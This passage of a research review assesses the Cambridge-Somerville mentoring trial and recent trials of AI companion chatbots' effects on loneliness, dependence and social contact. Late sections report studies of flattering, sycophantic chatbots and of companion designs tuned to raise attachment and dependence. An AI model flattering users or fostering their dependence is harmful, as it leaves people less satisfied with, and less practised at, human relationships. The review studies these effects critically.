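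A third possibility is that the boys, who were about 11 to 19 when the program closed at the end of 1945, had come to depend on their counselors and suffered from losing them. If this loss had driven many of them to crime, their court records should have shown it by 1948, but they did not. However, that follow-up measured only offending, so it would have missed the misery of a boy who lost his counselor but stayed out of court.

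Labeling also seems unlikely to explain much. Regular visits from a caseworker might mark a boy as a troublemaker, so that teachers and police treat him like one and he starts to see himself that way. Cabot included "average" boys to prevent this. If the police had paid the treatment group special attention, more of its members should have ended up in court, but the numbers in 1948 were almost the same. The treatment group did face more charges, though that difference could have been due to chance.

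Contact with delinquent peers is the best-supported explanation for the harm. McCord later found much of the harm among boys who had attended the summer camps, and *The Longitudinal‐Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending* (Welsh, 2025) still treats peer influence as a cause. However, counselors chose which boys went to camp, so those boys may have already differed from the ones who stayed home.

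Several of these explanations could be partly right at once. Zane, Welsh and Zimmerman (2016), in *Examining the Iatrogenic Effects of the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, reviewed the leading ones and concluded that there was no single grand explanation. The trial was not designed to distinguish between them. Each boy assigned to treatment by the coin toss received a package of services, including friendship, tutoring, medical care and perhaps camp, so the results can't show which part did the damage.

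### How strong the evidence of harm is

McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, including crime, health, marriage, work, leisure and political preferences, so some of the significant differences could be flukes. But flukes should favor each group about equally often. According to Northeastern University, where researchers now run the study, the treatment group did not do better on any outcome, and McCord found seven on which it did significantly worse. If these seven were independent flukes, the probability that all of them would show harm would be 1 in 2⁷, or 1 in 128. The true probability is higher because the outcomes are related. A man who drinks heavily is more likely to become ill, lose a good job and die young, so a few unlucky men could affect several results at once.

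The combined measure reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. McCord published it three years after her first report of harm, so she may have chosen its components already knowing which ones would differ.

The control group may also have had a slightly better start in life. Welsh and colleagues cite a calculation by the criminologist Denise Gottfredson that the control group had the better average on 19 of 20 characteristics measured before the program. Chance would produce a result that lopsided only about once in 50,000 trials if the characteristics were unrelated. But poverty, a bad neighborhood and trouble at school tend to go together, so one slightly unlucky random assignment could have tilted most of them in the control group's favor.

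The size of the differences matters more, and Gottfredson found them small. In one of the larger gaps, fathers were absent from 30.8% of the treatment group's homes and 22.9% of the control group's. Even if an absent father raised a boy's risk of an undesirable outcome by 20 percentage points, this gap would account for only 0.079 × 20, or 1.6 points, of the 10-point difference in outcomes. Welsh reports that father absence was not strongly associated with serious crime among these men. Some differences favored the treatment group. For example, 7.9% of its fathers were unemployed, compared with 18.7% of the control group's. Still, many small disadvantages could together explain part of the harm.

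McCord's first report, in 1978, compared the two groups as wholes and did not remove a man's matched partner when the man himself was missing, which lost some of the protection that pairing offered. Her 1981 analysis used 241 pairs. Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane later reanalyzed the crime results by pairs, and they emphasize in their conference abstract that the results differed depending on the type, frequency and seriousness of the offenses counted. Zane's curriculum vitae (2026) lists this work only as conference papers from 2015 and 2016. The claim that the program increased crime, which made the study famous, therefore needs more caution than the claim that the treated men did worse overall.

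The program also differed from modern mentoring. The participants were all boys, 91% were white, and their average age when it began was about 10. Their mentors were paid caseworkers who involved themselves in the whole family's affairs. Sayre-McCord was a volunteer Big Brother when he learned of his mother's results, and he quit because he became convinced that continuing would be wrong. His decision went further than the evidence, since nobody had tested his program yet. The later Big Brothers Big Sisters trials found mostly benefits, with no sign of delayed harm in the tax records.

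### The follow-up into old age

*Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) reports that 446 of the men had died, 42 were alive and 18 were missing. Among the 235 complete pairs, men in the treatment group were 1.05 times as likely to have died as those in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.11), but the difference was not statistically significant.

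This ratio is not very informative, because almost everyone dies by the age of 90. In the 235 pairs, 210 of the control men had died, so the ratio could not have exceeded 235/210, or 1.12, even if every man in the treatment group had died. The rate at which the men died is more useful. At any given age, the survivors in the treatment group were dying at 1.18 times the rate of those in the control group. The interval runs from 0.98 to 1.41, so their true rate could also have been slightly lower than the control group's. The median age at death was 69 in the treatment group and 70 in the control group.

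Welsh and colleagues' results neither confirm lasting harm nor rule it out, and every estimate was slightly in the direction of harm. They therefore go too far in concluding that the earlier harmful effect on mortality did not persist, as does a Northeastern University news story which reported that the men who received counseling "had lived just as long".

The later data weaken McCord's finding about early death. A large excess of early deaths would still show in these data, but only 18 men in the treatment group and 14 in the control group had died before the age of 40. A cutoff at 35 happened to produce a statistically significant result, but with so few deaths, moving the cutoff by a few years can change the result. Welsh told Northeastern that the earlier result might have been "a singular event".

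The new follow-up has no results yet on drinking, mental illness or work. Welsh and Zane are studying crime over the men's whole lives and have a book on the 75-year follow-up under contract for 2027.

### What the trial predicts about AI companions

The trial's clearest lesson for AI companions is that users' gratitude is not evidence of benefit. The men in the trial were sincere in their gratitude to their counselors, and the children who told Common Sense Media that AI sometimes understood them better than people do may be just as sincere. Ratings, testimonials and daily use can show that adolescents like a chatbot, but a chatbot could do well on all three and still make their lives worse.

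Without a control group, McCord would not have noticed the harm. She would have seen several hundred men from poor neighborhoods who praised their counselors, 42% of whom had a serious conviction, a grave diagnosis or an early death. She might well have concluded that the program had done its best for boys with hard lives. Similarly, if a company looks only at its own users and finds them lonely and depressed, it can't tell whether the chatbot made them so, helped a little or had no effect.

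The trial gives less reason to expect that AI companions will cause harm. *Long-Term Follow-Ups of Criminological Experiments* (2021) reviews 20 major trials that followed participants for at least ten years, and the effects were generally good. But some of the mechanisms McCord proposed, such as raised expectations, could also apply to chatbots. A chatbot can tell a 15-year-old every evening that her plan to become a surgeon is excellent and help with her biology homework, but it can't pay for college or introduce her to a surgeon. If McCord was right, such encouragement could leave some users more disappointed in their twenties than similar people who never received it. Labeling is less of a concern, since using a chatbot on a phone doesn't single anyone out in front of the neighbors.

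The other prediction is that harm could become apparent years after a study has found none. McCord found no difference in alcoholism when the men were in their twenties but did find one when they were in their forties. The harm may have developed in between, or it may have been present all along but too small to detect. Either way, the early result did not show that the program was safe. Some of the later outcomes, such as heart trouble and a disappointing career, could not have been measured in adolescents. If 14-year-olds use an AI companion in a two-month trial that finds no harm, the result will be reassuring about those two months but won't show how they will be doing at 25.

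## Whether talking to an AI companion reduces loneliness

AI companions are most obviously supposed to help with loneliness, which researchers can measure within weeks instead of decades. In randomized trials, adults usually feel less lonely just after talking to a chatbot. There is much less evidence that they still feel less lonely weeks later, and hardly any evidence about adolescents.

### Feeling heard

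Suppose a 16-year-old tells a chatbot that her friends went out without her. Within seconds it replies that being left out hurts, and asks whether this has happened before. She tells it more, and comes to feel that it understands. Psychologists call this "feeling heard", the belief that someone has grasped your thoughts and feelings and received them with attention, empathy and respect. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, propose that chatbots make users less lonely by making them feel heard. The chatbot doesn't need feelings for this to work, as long as its replies give the impression of them.

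The idea that talking to an AI companion could reduce loneliness comes from research on conversations between people. De Freitas and colleagues cite a program whose callers phoned participants two to five times a week and listened with empathy for about ten minutes. After four weeks, the participants were less lonely.

A conversation with a chatbot can bring short-term relief without making someone less lonely in general. Suppose a girl scores 40 on a 100-point loneliness scale before each evening's chat and 33 after it. If she still scores 40 before each chat a week later, the relief hasn't lasted. To find a lasting benefit, researchers have to measure users' loneliness when they haven't just been chatting and compare it with the loneliness of people who had no chatbot.

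### Just after a chat

De Freitas and colleagues' working paper describes four experiments, and the published version has five, all with adults, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. In one, participants with an average age of 41 spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by 6.8 points among those who talked to the chatbot and by 7.1 points among those who talked to a person. It rose by 4.9 points among those who did nothing, so comparing the chatbot with doing nothing makes its benefit look larger.

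De Freitas and colleagues tested too few people to establish their conclusions that the chatbot worked about as well as a person and better than YouTube. The analysis included only 54 people who had talked to the chatbot and 46 who had talked to a person. A rough calculation from the reported statistics gives a 95% interval for the difference between them, from the chatbot doing about 7 points worse than a person to 6 points better. Loneliness also fell by 3.1 points in the YouTube group. That drop was not statistically significant, but by the same rough method, neither was the difference between it and the drop in the chatbot group.

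The researchers told a further group that the chatbot was a person. Loneliness fell by 9.9 points among the 32 participants who believed this, not clearly more than among people who knew they were talking to a machine. The mentoring trials could not separate the effect of being listened to from the effect of knowing that someone had chosen to spend time with you. Being listened to may be enough, at least for 15 minutes of relief.

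The best evidence for how an AI companion reduces loneliness comes from an experiment with 1,381 adults (average age 40), who talked for 15 minutes to one of three chatbots built on GPT-4. The companion had instructions to be caring and friendly. The assistant helped with any topic but gave no emotional responses, and the third chatbot handled only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and it didn't change significantly with the third. When participants rated how much they had felt heard, the average was 71 out of 100 for the companion, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the third chatbot. In a statistical analysis, feeling heard accounted for at least twice as much of the companion's advantage as how competent the chatbot seemed.

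This experiment shows that a warm manner matters. It is weaker evidence that feeling heard matters, because people were randomly assigned to a chatbot but how heard they felt was not randomized. Someone who cheered up for another reason, such as a funny exchange, might have rated the chatbot as a better listener afterward.

Asking people how lonely they are both before and after they talk to a friendly chatbot may also suggest the expected answer. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 713 adults (average age 37) in which they asked about loneliness only after the conversation. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among those who had talked to the companion and 36.9 among those who got the grammar-and-arithmetic chatbot, an effect size of 0.40. The before-and-after questions therefore can't explain the whole effect, but 15 minutes with a chatbot that turns down most requests may have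 made the comparison group slightly lonelier.

### After weeks of daily use

De Freitas and colleagues' longest experiment lasted a week, and its participants averaged about 40 years old. One group talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each chat, while the control group did nothing but rate their loneliness once a day. The chatbot group's average loneliness score was 36.6 before chatting and 30.7 afterward. Their scores after chatting were significantly lower than the control group's on four of the seven days.

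The scores before chatting are a better test of whether the relief lasted until the next day, and they show no sign that it did. The control group averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth, no worse overall than the chatbot group's 36.6. Loneliness fell in both groups over the week, perhaps because the daily questions felt like someone checking in. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, accepts that the benefits do not build up from one session to the next.

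*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found that talking to the companion app Replika for three weeks did not significantly affect loneliness compared with playing word games. The trial assigned 183 adults aged 18 to 72 (average age 34) to do one or the other for at least ten minutes a day. Participants sent in screenshots as proof and averaged more than six days a week. The two groups also did not differ significantly in social health or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. However, only 155 people finished, and a trial of that size would probably miss any effect smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations.

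The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company after one and two weeks, but not after three. The questions were about whether participants wanted or needed someone to talk to "right now", so the result could mean either that chatting made people more interested in company or that it left them unsatisfied.

Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were also more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but they did not score higher on a separate measure of social health. As in the Cambridge-Somerville trial, participants' own reports of being helped were a poor guide to whether they had benefited.

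Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) report the trial most relevant to young people in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*. They recruited 296 students in their first semester of university, when most students are about 18 or 19. For two weeks, each student texted a chatbot called Sam every day, texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year, or wrote one sentence a day about what had happened. The researchers designed Sam to be an ideal friend who listened, validated feelings and asked follow-up questions.

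Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Only the drop in the peer group was statistically significant. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that the chatbot, Sam, eased negative moods, but this didn't make the students less lonely two weeks later. In an interview with Hepburn, in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li compared Sam to a painkiller, which relieves a symptom for a while without treating its cause.

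Li and colleagues used an AI model to rate about 2,000 daily conversations, and it rated Sam as more empathetic than the human partners. But it rated students as less empathetic toward Sam than students in the other group were toward each other. Li suspects that people become less lonely partly by giving support, which makes them feel that they matter to someone. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it, because texting a peer differed from texting Sam in many other ways.

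A simpler explanation is that students in the peer group had each gained an acquaintance. Loneliness questionnaires include questions about whether people lack companionship, and a student who has been texting a classmate for two weeks has a new reason to answer no. About a third of the pairs exchanged contact details, and 33% kept chatting when the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week, compared with 14% of those who chatted with Sam.

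PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports that college students who used Replika were less lonely than a comparison group one, three and five months later. This finding conflicts with Guingrich and Graziano's trial of the same app. If students weren't randomly assigned to use Replika, the groups may also have differed in other ways.

### Why heavy users were lonelier

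Another trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), is often cited as evidence that chatbots make people lonely. In this joint study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, researchers asked 981 adults (average age 40) to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice).

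The assigned condition made almost no difference to loneliness. People who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely than those who typed, and people who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but these differences were all less than a twentieth of a point on a scale from 1 to 4. Even these differences are uncertain, because the analysis adjusted for how long people used ChatGPT, and the voices had led people to use it for longer. Adjusting for something that the assigned condition has changed can undo the balance that random assignment created.

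The researchers found clearer differences between light and heavy users. Average daily use ranged from about one to 28 minutes. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end and socialized less with other people, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' initial loneliness and socializing. Heavier users also scored higher on emotional dependence and on problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

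But nobody assigned people to be heavy users, so the loneliness may have come first, just as trouble may have come first for the Cambridge-Somerville boys who got more treatment. If a man's best friend moves away in the second week, he may end the month lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more because his evenings are empty. Adjusting for his loneliness at the start of the month doesn't account for this, because he wasn't lonely yet. The link is a reason to look for harm, but it doesn't prove harm. Researchers have got closer to an answer by surveying adults repeatedly over a year, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes. They have also had people stop using AI for two weeks, as in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026).

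The near-null result across conditions has a different weakness. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so random assignment allowed a fair comparison only between kinds of chatbot use. If all nine conditions had made people equally lonelier, the comparison would still have shown no difference. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people, but without a group that had no chatbot, Fang and colleagues could not rule out holidays or the time of year as the cause.

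### An app that sends students to other people

The most encouraging result over several weeks comes from an app called Flourish. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US colleges to either the app or a waitlist for six weeks. They asked the app group to use it at least twice a week. Students report how they feel, talk to a chatbot called Sunnie, and then get a suggested activity. Some suggestions are things like journaling or a walk outdoors, but others involve other people, such as paying someone a compliment or having a deeper conversation with a friend.

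Students with the app and students on the waitlist both became less lonely over the semester, but the app group did so slightly faster. The app group's sense of belonging also grew, while the waitlist group's stayed about the same. Cachia and colleagues found no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. To their credit, they used an intent-to-treat analysis.

But the loneliness result is fragile. If the app had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in 25, and the researchers tested more than a dozen outcomes. Students on a waitlist also know they are not getting the app, which may affect their answers. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third, De Freitas, advises it and owns shares.

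Even if the benefit is real, talking to Sunnie may not have caused it. Cachia and colleagues suspect that much of it came from the suggestions to do something with other people. Students used the app for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week, far less than participants in the other trials spent talking to chatbots, so what they did offline plausibly mattered more. Cachia and colleagues could have tested this by giving a third group the same chatbot without the suggestions.

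### Why the results differ

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Length | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single sessions | Adults, average ages 37 to 41 | Another person, YouTube, doing nothing or a less caring chatbot | 15 minutes | Lower just after the chat |
| De Freitas and colleagues, daily sessions | Adults, average age 40 | Daily questionnaire only | 1 week | Lower after each chat, with no sign of a lasting drop |
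| Li and colleagues | First-semester university students | A peer or a one-sentence journal | 2 weeks | Same as journaling; only the peer group improved |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Adults aged 18 to 72 | Word games | 3 weeks | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Adults, average age 40 | Other ways of using ChatGPT | 4 weeks | Almost no difference between conditions |
| Cachia and colleagues | US undergraduates | Waitlist | 6 weeks | Slightly larger drop with the app |

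Most of the disagreement is about timing. The clear benefits all appear within minutes of a conversation, and even Sam, which didn't reduce loneliness over two weeks, made students feel less bad on the day. A chatbot can plausibly make people feel better soon after a conversation without making them less lonely over the following weeks.

The comparison group explains some of the rest. Word games and journaling gave people something new to do each day, and researchers took an interest in whether they did it. A waitlist offers neither, so any activity that students expect to help has a good chance of beating it. If Flourish had been compared with a daily journal instead of a waitlist, it might have looked no better.

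A lack of memory is an unlikely explanation. De Freitas objects that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations, which would make it a weaker companion than the one in his week-long experiment. But Li told Hepburn that the team had built memory into Sam, so it could return to a subject the student had mentioned days before.

De Freitas's other, stronger objection is that the paired students had met briefly in person before they started texting. Petrova (2026) also notes this in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. That meeting may have built some trust and may account for part of the peers' success. But it can't explain why Sam did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal, since neither the Sam group nor the journal group had a partner to meet.

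The longer trials may also conflict less than they seem. Flourish's effect was so small that Li and colleagues or Guingrich and Graziano could easily have missed an effect that size. All three results are compatible with chatbots producing a very small lasting benefit, but also with the chatbot doing nothing by itself and Flourish helping because it encouraged students to connect with one another.

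### What is known about adolescents

No completed randomized trial appears to have tested whether an AI companion reduces loneliness in people under 18. A related field experiment, listed in the AEA RCT Registry as *Guiding Adolescents' Appropriate Use of AI for Emotional Support* (2026), is due to run until the end of 2027, but it will teach students how to use AI rather than test whether a companion helps them. In *Effects of low-intensity secondary theory-based Chatbot intervention for adolescents with digital addictions*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) plan to give adolescents a chatbot to help with compulsive gaming and social media use. Reviews can make the evidence on this age group look larger than it is. For example, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* covers "adolescents and young adults", which it defines as people aged 15 to 39.

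The students in Li and colleagues' trial are the nearest substitute for adolescents, since many were only a few months past 17. Brief relief probably carries over to adolescents, because a 15-year-old can feel heard as easily as an adult. The lack of a lasting effect is less certain to carry over. Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, told UBC that university students have many chances to meet people, and that a companion might be more useful to truly isolated people. She gave the example of elderly adults, but a 14-year-old who sits alone at lunch may be in a similar position.

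Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, which left less room for improvement. This can't fully explain why Sam failed, because the students who texted a peer were about as lonely at the start and did improve. But it means nobody has tested Sam on the young people who might need it most.

A chatbot's value also depends on what it would replace. Li and colleagues gave their students a peer who had agreed to text every day, and an isolated adolescent usually has no such person. If the alternative is an evening alone, even an hour's relief is worth something. But a school that can pair up its new students has a cheap option that did better than the chatbot in the only trial to compare them over two weeks.

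## Dependence on the AI and less time with people

Mentoring research predicts that the effect of an hour with a chatbot depends on whether it replaces an hour alone or an hour with a friend. In Rhodes's model, mentors help partly by improving how young people get on with parents, teachers and friends. By the same reasoning, a mentor or chatbot that replaces those people should leave a young person worse off, even if the conversations are pleasant.

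The prediction that young people will come to depend on AI companions and spend less time with people rests more on theory than on trials. Rhodes's test gave only weak support to the idea that mentors help young people by improving their other relationships, and dependence on the counselors is one of several possible explanations for the harm in the Cambridge-Somerville trial. Ordinary mentors also have little opportunity to displace other people in a child's life because they see the child for only a few hours a month, whereas a child can use a chatbot every evening.

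### Dependence and displacement

Emotional dependence means that a young person needs the chatbot in order to feel all right and is distressed when it is unavailable. Displacement means giving the chatbot time or confidences that would otherwise have gone to people. Either can happen without the other. A boy who talks to a chatbot character after midnight may see his friends as much as ever but panic when the app is down. A girl who asks ChatGPT for homework help instead of calling a friend from class loses that conversation, even though she might hardly miss ChatGPT if it vanished.

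Researchers usually measure dependence by asking about it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 2,028 UK adults were asked each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. At the end of the study, participants could also say goodbye to the AI, which took a little extra time. The 44% who did reported much more sadness at parting than the rest (66 out of 100, compared with 36), so the goodbyes may reflect more than politeness.

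Displacement is harder to measure because it depends on what would have happened without the chatbot. Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, asked 843 users aged 18 to 29 whether they thought companion AI had cut into their offline social lives. But, like the Cambridge-Somerville men, users can only guess how their lives would otherwise have gone. A better study would randomly assign people to use more or less AI, then count the hours they spend with others, the people they see or the dinners they eat alone. Even those counts could miss a change, such as a girl spending as much time with her friends as before but no longer telling them what is troubling her.

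### From loneliness to chatbots

Depending on a chatbot and spending less time with people could reinforce each other. Suppose a lonely 15-year-old starts talking to a chatbot after school. She doesn't message anyone from her class because she has already talked about her day. After some months, she is out of practice at starting conversations, and her classmates have stopped inviting her to things. She is now lonelier than before, so she talks to the chatbot more.

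The best evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots comes from *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026). Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries every four months for a year. Participants were 40 years old on average, and between 26% and 30% were using chatbots socially at any given time, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

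People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more in the next, as did people who scored lower on a broader measure of social connection. An increase in chatbot use also predicted more emotional isolation four months later, but it did not predict a significant drop in social connection.

Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science in an interview that social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which a few months of chatting would not change much. That explanation is reasonable, but the effect may be a fluke, because it appeared on only one of two measures, that measure was a single question, and the analysis was exploratory.

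Something else could also have caused both the chatbot use and the isolation. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as moving house or a breakup, and chatbot use did not rise after them. But a falling-out with a close friend or a slowly developing depression could still make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to a chatbot. Folk therefore told 404 Media that he would not call the pattern a "spiral", though he finds it suggestive of one. The study makes it fairly credible that lonely adults turn to chatbots, but it is much weaker evidence that chatbots then make them lonelier.

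### From chatbots to less time with people

In Fang and colleagues' study, the people who used ChatGPT most socialized less, but the researchers hadn't assigned them to heavy use, so this doesn't establish that heavy use was the reason. Four randomized trials give better evidence on whether AI use changes people's social lives.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 adult ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the websites, and the researchers checked participants' accounts for messages sent from other devices.

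After two weeks, the people who abstained from AI were 0.10 SD less lonely than the control group, so the average abstainer was less lonely than about 54% of the control group. They also reported more in-person interactions (by 0.18 SD) and more social support. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they could use AI again.

These participants used AI mainly for work. Only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection, so the trial is better evidence about AI displacing contact with people than about AI companionship. Some participants had asked a relative for a recipe or brainstormed with a colleague when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Others had more free time. A chatbot could also displace contact with people for an adolescent who does her homework with it and never thinks of it as a friend.

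The effect is small and somewhat uncertain. Zhao and colleagues had planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 SD or more, and chance alone would produce a loneliness result this large about one time in 35. Participants also knew that they were giving up AI and may have made an extra effort to see people. More people dropped out of the control group (26%) than the abstaining group (14%), though an analysis that adjusted for dropout gave similar results. If AI had been taking up hours that people would otherwise have spent with friends, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping. They did not, although people who had used ChatGPT for longer did benefit more.

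Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, tested something closer to companionship by asking a random half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The group that had daily conversations became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the sample was 12,365 people and that this group also spent less time with friends and family, even though they rated their AI conversations as more pleasant than the control group rated theirs.

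This is the strongest evidence so far that personal conversations with AI can displace time with people. However, with more than 12,000 participants, even a very small effect can be statistically significant. The comparison group also had no daily task. Someone who describes their problems every day for a month may feel worse whether they use a chatbot or a diary, and Fréget himself suggested to Osmonbekov that the conversations may have prolonged brooding. A third group that wrote about personal matters without an AI would have helped to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of describing problems every day.

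| Trial | Participants | What the researchers varied | Contact with people | Loneliness and related feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 US adults | No AI for 14 days or for one day | More in person without AI | Less lonely without AI |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | A daily personal AI conversation or no change, for 28 days | Less, with more dinners alone | Lonelier with daily conversations |
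| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults | A flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or none, for 3 weeks | No difference between flattering and neutral AI | Less satisfied with social life after flattering AI |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | How much the AI acted like a friend, for 4 weeks | No difference in a combined score for social connection and loneliness | Same combined score |

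*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on personal advice. Participants who talked to an AI that agreed with them spent as much time with other people as those who talked to a neutral one. But they rated their satisfaction with their social interactions lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

Neither this result nor Kirk and colleagues' null result rules out displacement, because both, like Fang and colleagues' trial, compare one kind of AI use with another. Kirk and colleagues also had a group who talked to the AI only once. People who had discussed their feelings with it for a month were no worse off emotionally than that group. This fits poorly with the French results, although people were not randomly assigned to the studies.

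### Less practice with people

The next part of the loop has the least evidence, and it is where adolescents are most likely to differ from adults. Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, argues that teenagers learn to resolve conflicts and see other points of view through emotionally charged moments with friends, partners and family. Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* describes the article in which Ha and her co-authors, two of them high school students aged 16 and 17, make this case. In one of their examples, a teenager argues with a partner and then asks a chatbot for reassurance instead of talking to the partner.

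The argument is plausible, but no trial appears to have tested whether adolescents who talk to chatbots become worse at dealing with people. Ha is now recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study of their digital interactions, which may help answer this question.

A separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests one way practice might decline. In it, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a flattering or a neutral AI. Those who got the flattering AI expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand the problem would take more effort (0.18 SD), and they felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (0.26 SD). Someone who feels that way may never talk to a friend about the problem, but the experiment didn't measure what people did afterward.

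Chatbots can also encourage people to talk to each other. In research that Dunn described to the Association for Psychological Science, people who needed to have a difficult conversation either prepared for it with an AI or talked to the AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. This result fits the mentoring prediction for a supporter who strengthens other relationships. The AI's role was limited to helping the person work out how to begin.

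### From less contact to more loneliness

Few would dispute that losing company makes people lonelier, and Li and colleagues' trial showed that gaining it can help: first-year university students became less lonely after two weeks of texting a peer. It is less clear whether chatbots affect loneliness by changing how much time people spend with others. In Zhao and colleagues' deactivation trial, people who were socializing more after one week tended to be less lonely at the end. But the trial randomized only AI use, not socializing, so people who already felt less lonely may have gone out more.

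*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI aged 18 to 90, with an average age of 30, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were more involved with chatbots at the start were usually still more involved a year later. Those who were more involved at follow-up spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being.

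For each SD of additional chatbot use at follow-up, people spent 0.17 SD less time with others. Each SD of time with others went with about 0.14 SD higher well-being. Reduced time with others therefore accounts for only about 0.02 SD (0.17 × 0.14) of the link between chatbot use and lower well-being, which is too small for anyone to notice in their own life.

Zhang and colleagues' estimates don't support their conclusion that sustained users had lower well-being mainly because they had less in-person contact. After they accounted for in-person contact, chatbot use was still associated with well-being about 0.06 SD lower, more than twice the difference that contact explained. The remaining difference was not statistically significant, which makes it uncertain but doesn't show that it is zero.

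A bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside well-being and current chatbot use. A man who became depressed in the eleventh month might report seeing fewer people, talking to chatbots more and feeling worse, all because of the depression. Chatbot use in the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later. Several of the well-being questions were also about loneliness, belonging and support from others, so some correlation with time spent with people is almost guaranteed.

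The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. Heavy users and people with high well-being were less likely to come back. If many of the dropouts were heavy users who were doing well, the remaining sample would make heavy use look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but the correction may not have removed all of the bias.

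People who used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to be using them for companionship a year later, even after the researchers accounted for initial companionship use. A company that sells an app for entertainment or homework may therefore end up running a companion service for some of its users.

### Features that raise dependence

Kirk and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that design affects attachment. They altered the internal activity of one language model to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, with jokes, expressions of emotion and signs of interest in a relationship. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

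The friendlier versions raised sadness at parting by 6 points out of 100 and made people want AI companionship more in the future. People became more attached to the friendly AI over time but enjoyed it less. Its lead over the colder versions in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points at the start to 4 by the twentieth conversation. Attachment was strongest with the moderately friendly version, and the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from the unaltered model to that level of friendliness.

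Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of developing dependence because their attachment grew while their enjoyment fell. That figure is not alarming by itself, since about a quarter of people may land in this group by chance if both scores are noisy. The comparison between versions of the AI is more informative. For every 11 people who discussed personal topics with a friendlier AI instead of politics with a colder one, about one additional person showed this pattern.

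Participants could easily tell whether the AI remembered earlier conversations, but surprisingly, its memory mostly made no difference to their attachment. A companion that remembers two years of someone's life might have a larger effect than one that remembers four weeks.

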